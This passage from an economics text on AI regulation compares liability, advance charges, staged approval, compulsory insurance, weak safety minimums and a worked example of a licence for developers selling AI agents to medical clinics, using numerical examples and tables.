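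An entry restriction can help here because protected profits give the developer more to lose. If the restriction doubled the company's value to $5 billion, the developer would spend about $14 million on safety. But buyers would pay for that extra value through higher prices, and the developer would still spend less than the best amount. If the restriction left so few developers that the government could not let one fail, their owners might expect a rescue and take less care.

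*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares charging a developer for actual harm with charging it in advance for expected harm. Both work if everyone agrees on the risks and the developer can pay in full. Suppose a release would earn $100 million and has a 10% chance of doing $1.5 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $150 million, so the developer should not release the system. But if the developer is charged only for actual harm and can pay no more than the $100 million it earns, it expects to pay only $10 million and releases the system anyway. An advance charge of $150 million would prevent the release.

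Damages can also fail to deter a developer that can pay them. If it believes the chance of harm is 1% instead of 10%, it expects to pay $15 million and again releases the system. The liability formula from the earlier race model has the same limits because it assumes that the developer can pay and knows the true probability of harm.

An advance charge does not fully solve the problem of differing beliefs. The ideal charge is higher for optimistic developers, so they would have a reason to pretend to be worried. In a later version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) find that advance charges can produce the right final decision about release but may lead to too much experimentation beforehand.

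They recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system can go on general release or needs a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it decides whether to allow general release. Unlike a restriction on new sellers, this process can apply to incumbents' systems too.

The two versions differ on how well approval works. In the 2025 version, the developer has already designed its system, and approval achieves the best outcome. In the earlier version, the developer also chooses how ambitious the system should be, and it may choose one that is too risky. The regulator could threaten to refuse any such system. But once the developer has paid to build it and a trial has gone well, refusing would waste a useful product, so the developer has little reason to believe the threat. Liability may therefore be useful alongside approval, because it gives the developer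 a reason to consider harm when designing the system.

### When insurance improves care

Insurance can ensure that victims receive compensation even if the developer is worth less than the harm it causes. It can also make the developer less careful, because the insurer pays. Trout examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard.

In the example above, suppose the developer must insure against the full $10 billion loss. If the insurer can observe safety spending and charges a premium equal to the expected loss, the developer spends the best amount on safety, $20 million, and pays another $20 million for the premium. If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the developer does, the developer has no financial reason to spend anything on safety. Insurance does better than no insurance only if the premium changes by more than a quarter of any change in the expected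 loss.

Insurers can inspect a developer, charge it less if it is safer, make it pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover it. They can also pay for safety research that several clients would use but none would fund alone. However, insurers, like auditors, may compete by being lenient. Trout notes that critics of relying on insurers have found them charging too little to win business, and encouraging clients to meet requirements only on paper or hide information.

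According to Trout, insurance could improve developers' care most where catastrophic accidents would harm people other than customers. Customers do little to discourage such accidents, and developers are likely to underestimate them. Insurance could help less with small risks and faulty products, because customers already put pressure on the developer.

Trout recommends a narrow legal requirement that developers insure against catastrophic risks. He would encourage a single specialised insurer for the leading developers, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would also forbid a developer to rely solely on an insurer it owns, since this would not really transfer the risk. His proposal would restrict competition among insurers rather than developers. It is plausible for a small industry, but Trout does not compare insurance with licensing in depth. He also works for an AI underwriting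 company, though he says it did not fund the research.

Compulsory insurance can itself restrict entry, because a newcomer that cannot get insurance cannot sell. If premiums reflect safety, this keeps out unsafe newcomers more than safe ones. If insurers instead charge every newcomer more because it has no track record, the premium works like an entry fee. Insurance can also make audits more reliable, because an insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to choose a strict auditor, whereas the developer may prefer a lenient one.

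### Why a weak rule can reduce safety

A minimum safety standard can make a product less safe when two companies contribute to its safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. The provider invests in safety first, and the specialist can then add to it. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

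In a version of the paper's main example, each point of final safety earns $1 million, which the companies split equally. A company that adds *p* points pays (*p*²/100) million dollars. With no rule, each company adds 25 points.

| Rule | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit ($m) | Specialist's profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
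| Final product must reach 49 | 0 | 49 | 49 | 24.5 | 0.5 |
| Provider must reach 50 and final product 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

A rule requiring the specialist to reach 49 points lowers the safety of a product that already scores 50. The provider stops investing because it knows that the specialist must reach 49 even if the provider does nothing. In this example, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 has the same effect, so a rule could reduce safety by up to a quarter. A minimum above 50 raises safety, although it still lets the provider leave most of the work to the specialist.

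Suitable rules for both companies can raise safety and each company's profits. Each wants the other to invest more in safety but can't trust it to do so without a rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation, a more favourable explanation than a wish to keep out competitors.

The rule can backfire only by displacing safety investment that companies would have made voluntarily. If customers could not see safety and paid nothing extra for it, neither company in the model would invest without a rule, so even a weak minimum would help. Backfiring is therefore a greater danger for ordinary product faults that customers notice than for harm to third parties.

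### Judging a licence proposal from start to finish

Suppose a government proposes a licence for new companies that sell AI agents to medical clinics. The licence costs $20 million, made up of a $1 million fee, $12 million of paperwork and $7 million of testing that unsafe developers would fail. Officials will accept only four applications a year, and existing sellers will be exempt for five years. A newcomer can adapt a freely available model for $2 million and make its product safe for another $10 million.

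Clinics may never notice a missing safeguard, so the analyst considers two cases, one in which accidents expose an unsafe developer after five years on average and one in which they take 50. The table shows the results of applying the bad-news model to the proposal and four alternatives. The analyst assumes that the test works, and that an audit would expose an unsafe developer within a year on average and cost each developer $0.5 million a year.

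| Rule | Safe share of entrants if accidents take 5 years to expose unsafe developers | Safe share if they take 50 years | Price of output in the 5-year case ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 43% | 48% | 9.0 |
| $8 million entry fee | 100% | 48% | 4.0 |
| Licence as proposed | 100% | 100% | 6.4 |
| Test alone | 100% | 100% | 3.8 |
| Yearly audit alone | 100% | 100% | 2.9 |

The proposed licence is better than no rule in this example, but all of its benefit comes from the test. The fee and paperwork raise the price from $3.8 million to $6.4 million without making any more entrants safe. An entry fee of $8 million, which the public would receive, would work about as well as the test if accidents exposed unsafe developers quickly, but would achieve almost nothing if accidents exposed them slowly.

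The analyst next considers whether developers stay careful after entry. Suppose a developer could save $1 million a year by skipping later safety checks, with a 10% chance that clinics find out and leave, and also has a 10% chance each year of leaving the market for other reasons. It must then earn about $2.2 million a year above its running costs to stay careful. It earns $3.8 million with the test alone, which is enough without protection from competitors. If the chance of discovery were only 5%, it would need $4.4 million. The extra cost of the full licence would then keep prices high enough to make it careful, but a short yearly repeat of the test would probably do so more cheaply.

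The exemption for incumbents is harder to defend because it lets unsafe ones continue for five years while newcomers pay for the test. The licence covers only companies that adapt models, so the original provider might reduce its own safety work. The analyst should recommend testing every seller and setting a minimum standard for the provider too.

The test should also cover harm to people outside the clinics, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers, because clinics may not pay to prevent it. A newcomer that earns $3.8 million a year is worth about $19 million, so if it could cause $80 million of damage to outsiders, liability alone might lead it to spend only about half the best amount on prevention. Compulsory insurance could raise its spending to the best amount if the insurer checked how careful the developer was.

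Companies that adapt existing models for clinics are probably not in a dangerous race, but the limit of four applications a year could start one by rewarding those that apply first. It would also turn the licence into a quota, so the analyst should recommend removing the limit.

The evidence from midwifery and home repair supports a simpler licence only if the licensing test works, so the government should try the test on past AI systems before relying on it.

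On these facts, the analyst should oppose the licence as drafted. A better proposal would require every seller to pass the test, repeat a shorter version each year, and carry insurance for harm to outsiders. It would have no paperwork and no limit on applications. An effective audit would be cheaper than the test, but an audit like Illinois's, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework, might not expose an unsafe developer within a year.

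Several facts would change this verdict:

| If the analyst finds that... | The recommendation becomes... |
|---|---|
| Audits expose unsafe developers within a year and cost each developer less than $1.4 million a year | Replace the test with audits |
| Unsafe developers can learn to pass the test, but accidents expose them within five years | Replace the test with a fee of about $8 million |
| Unsafe developers can learn to pass the test, and accidents take 50 years to expose them | Drop the licence and rely on liability backed by insurance |
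| The test does not work, but newcomers already have to sink $10 million or more and accidents expose unsafe ones within five years | Charge no entry fee, because it would only raise prices |
| Most clinics would switch to more dangerous unlicensed systems | Do not introduce the licence unless the government can require clinics to use licensed systems |
| Newcomers are racing to train their own advanced models | Require tests during development as well as before sale, with the same rules for every developer |
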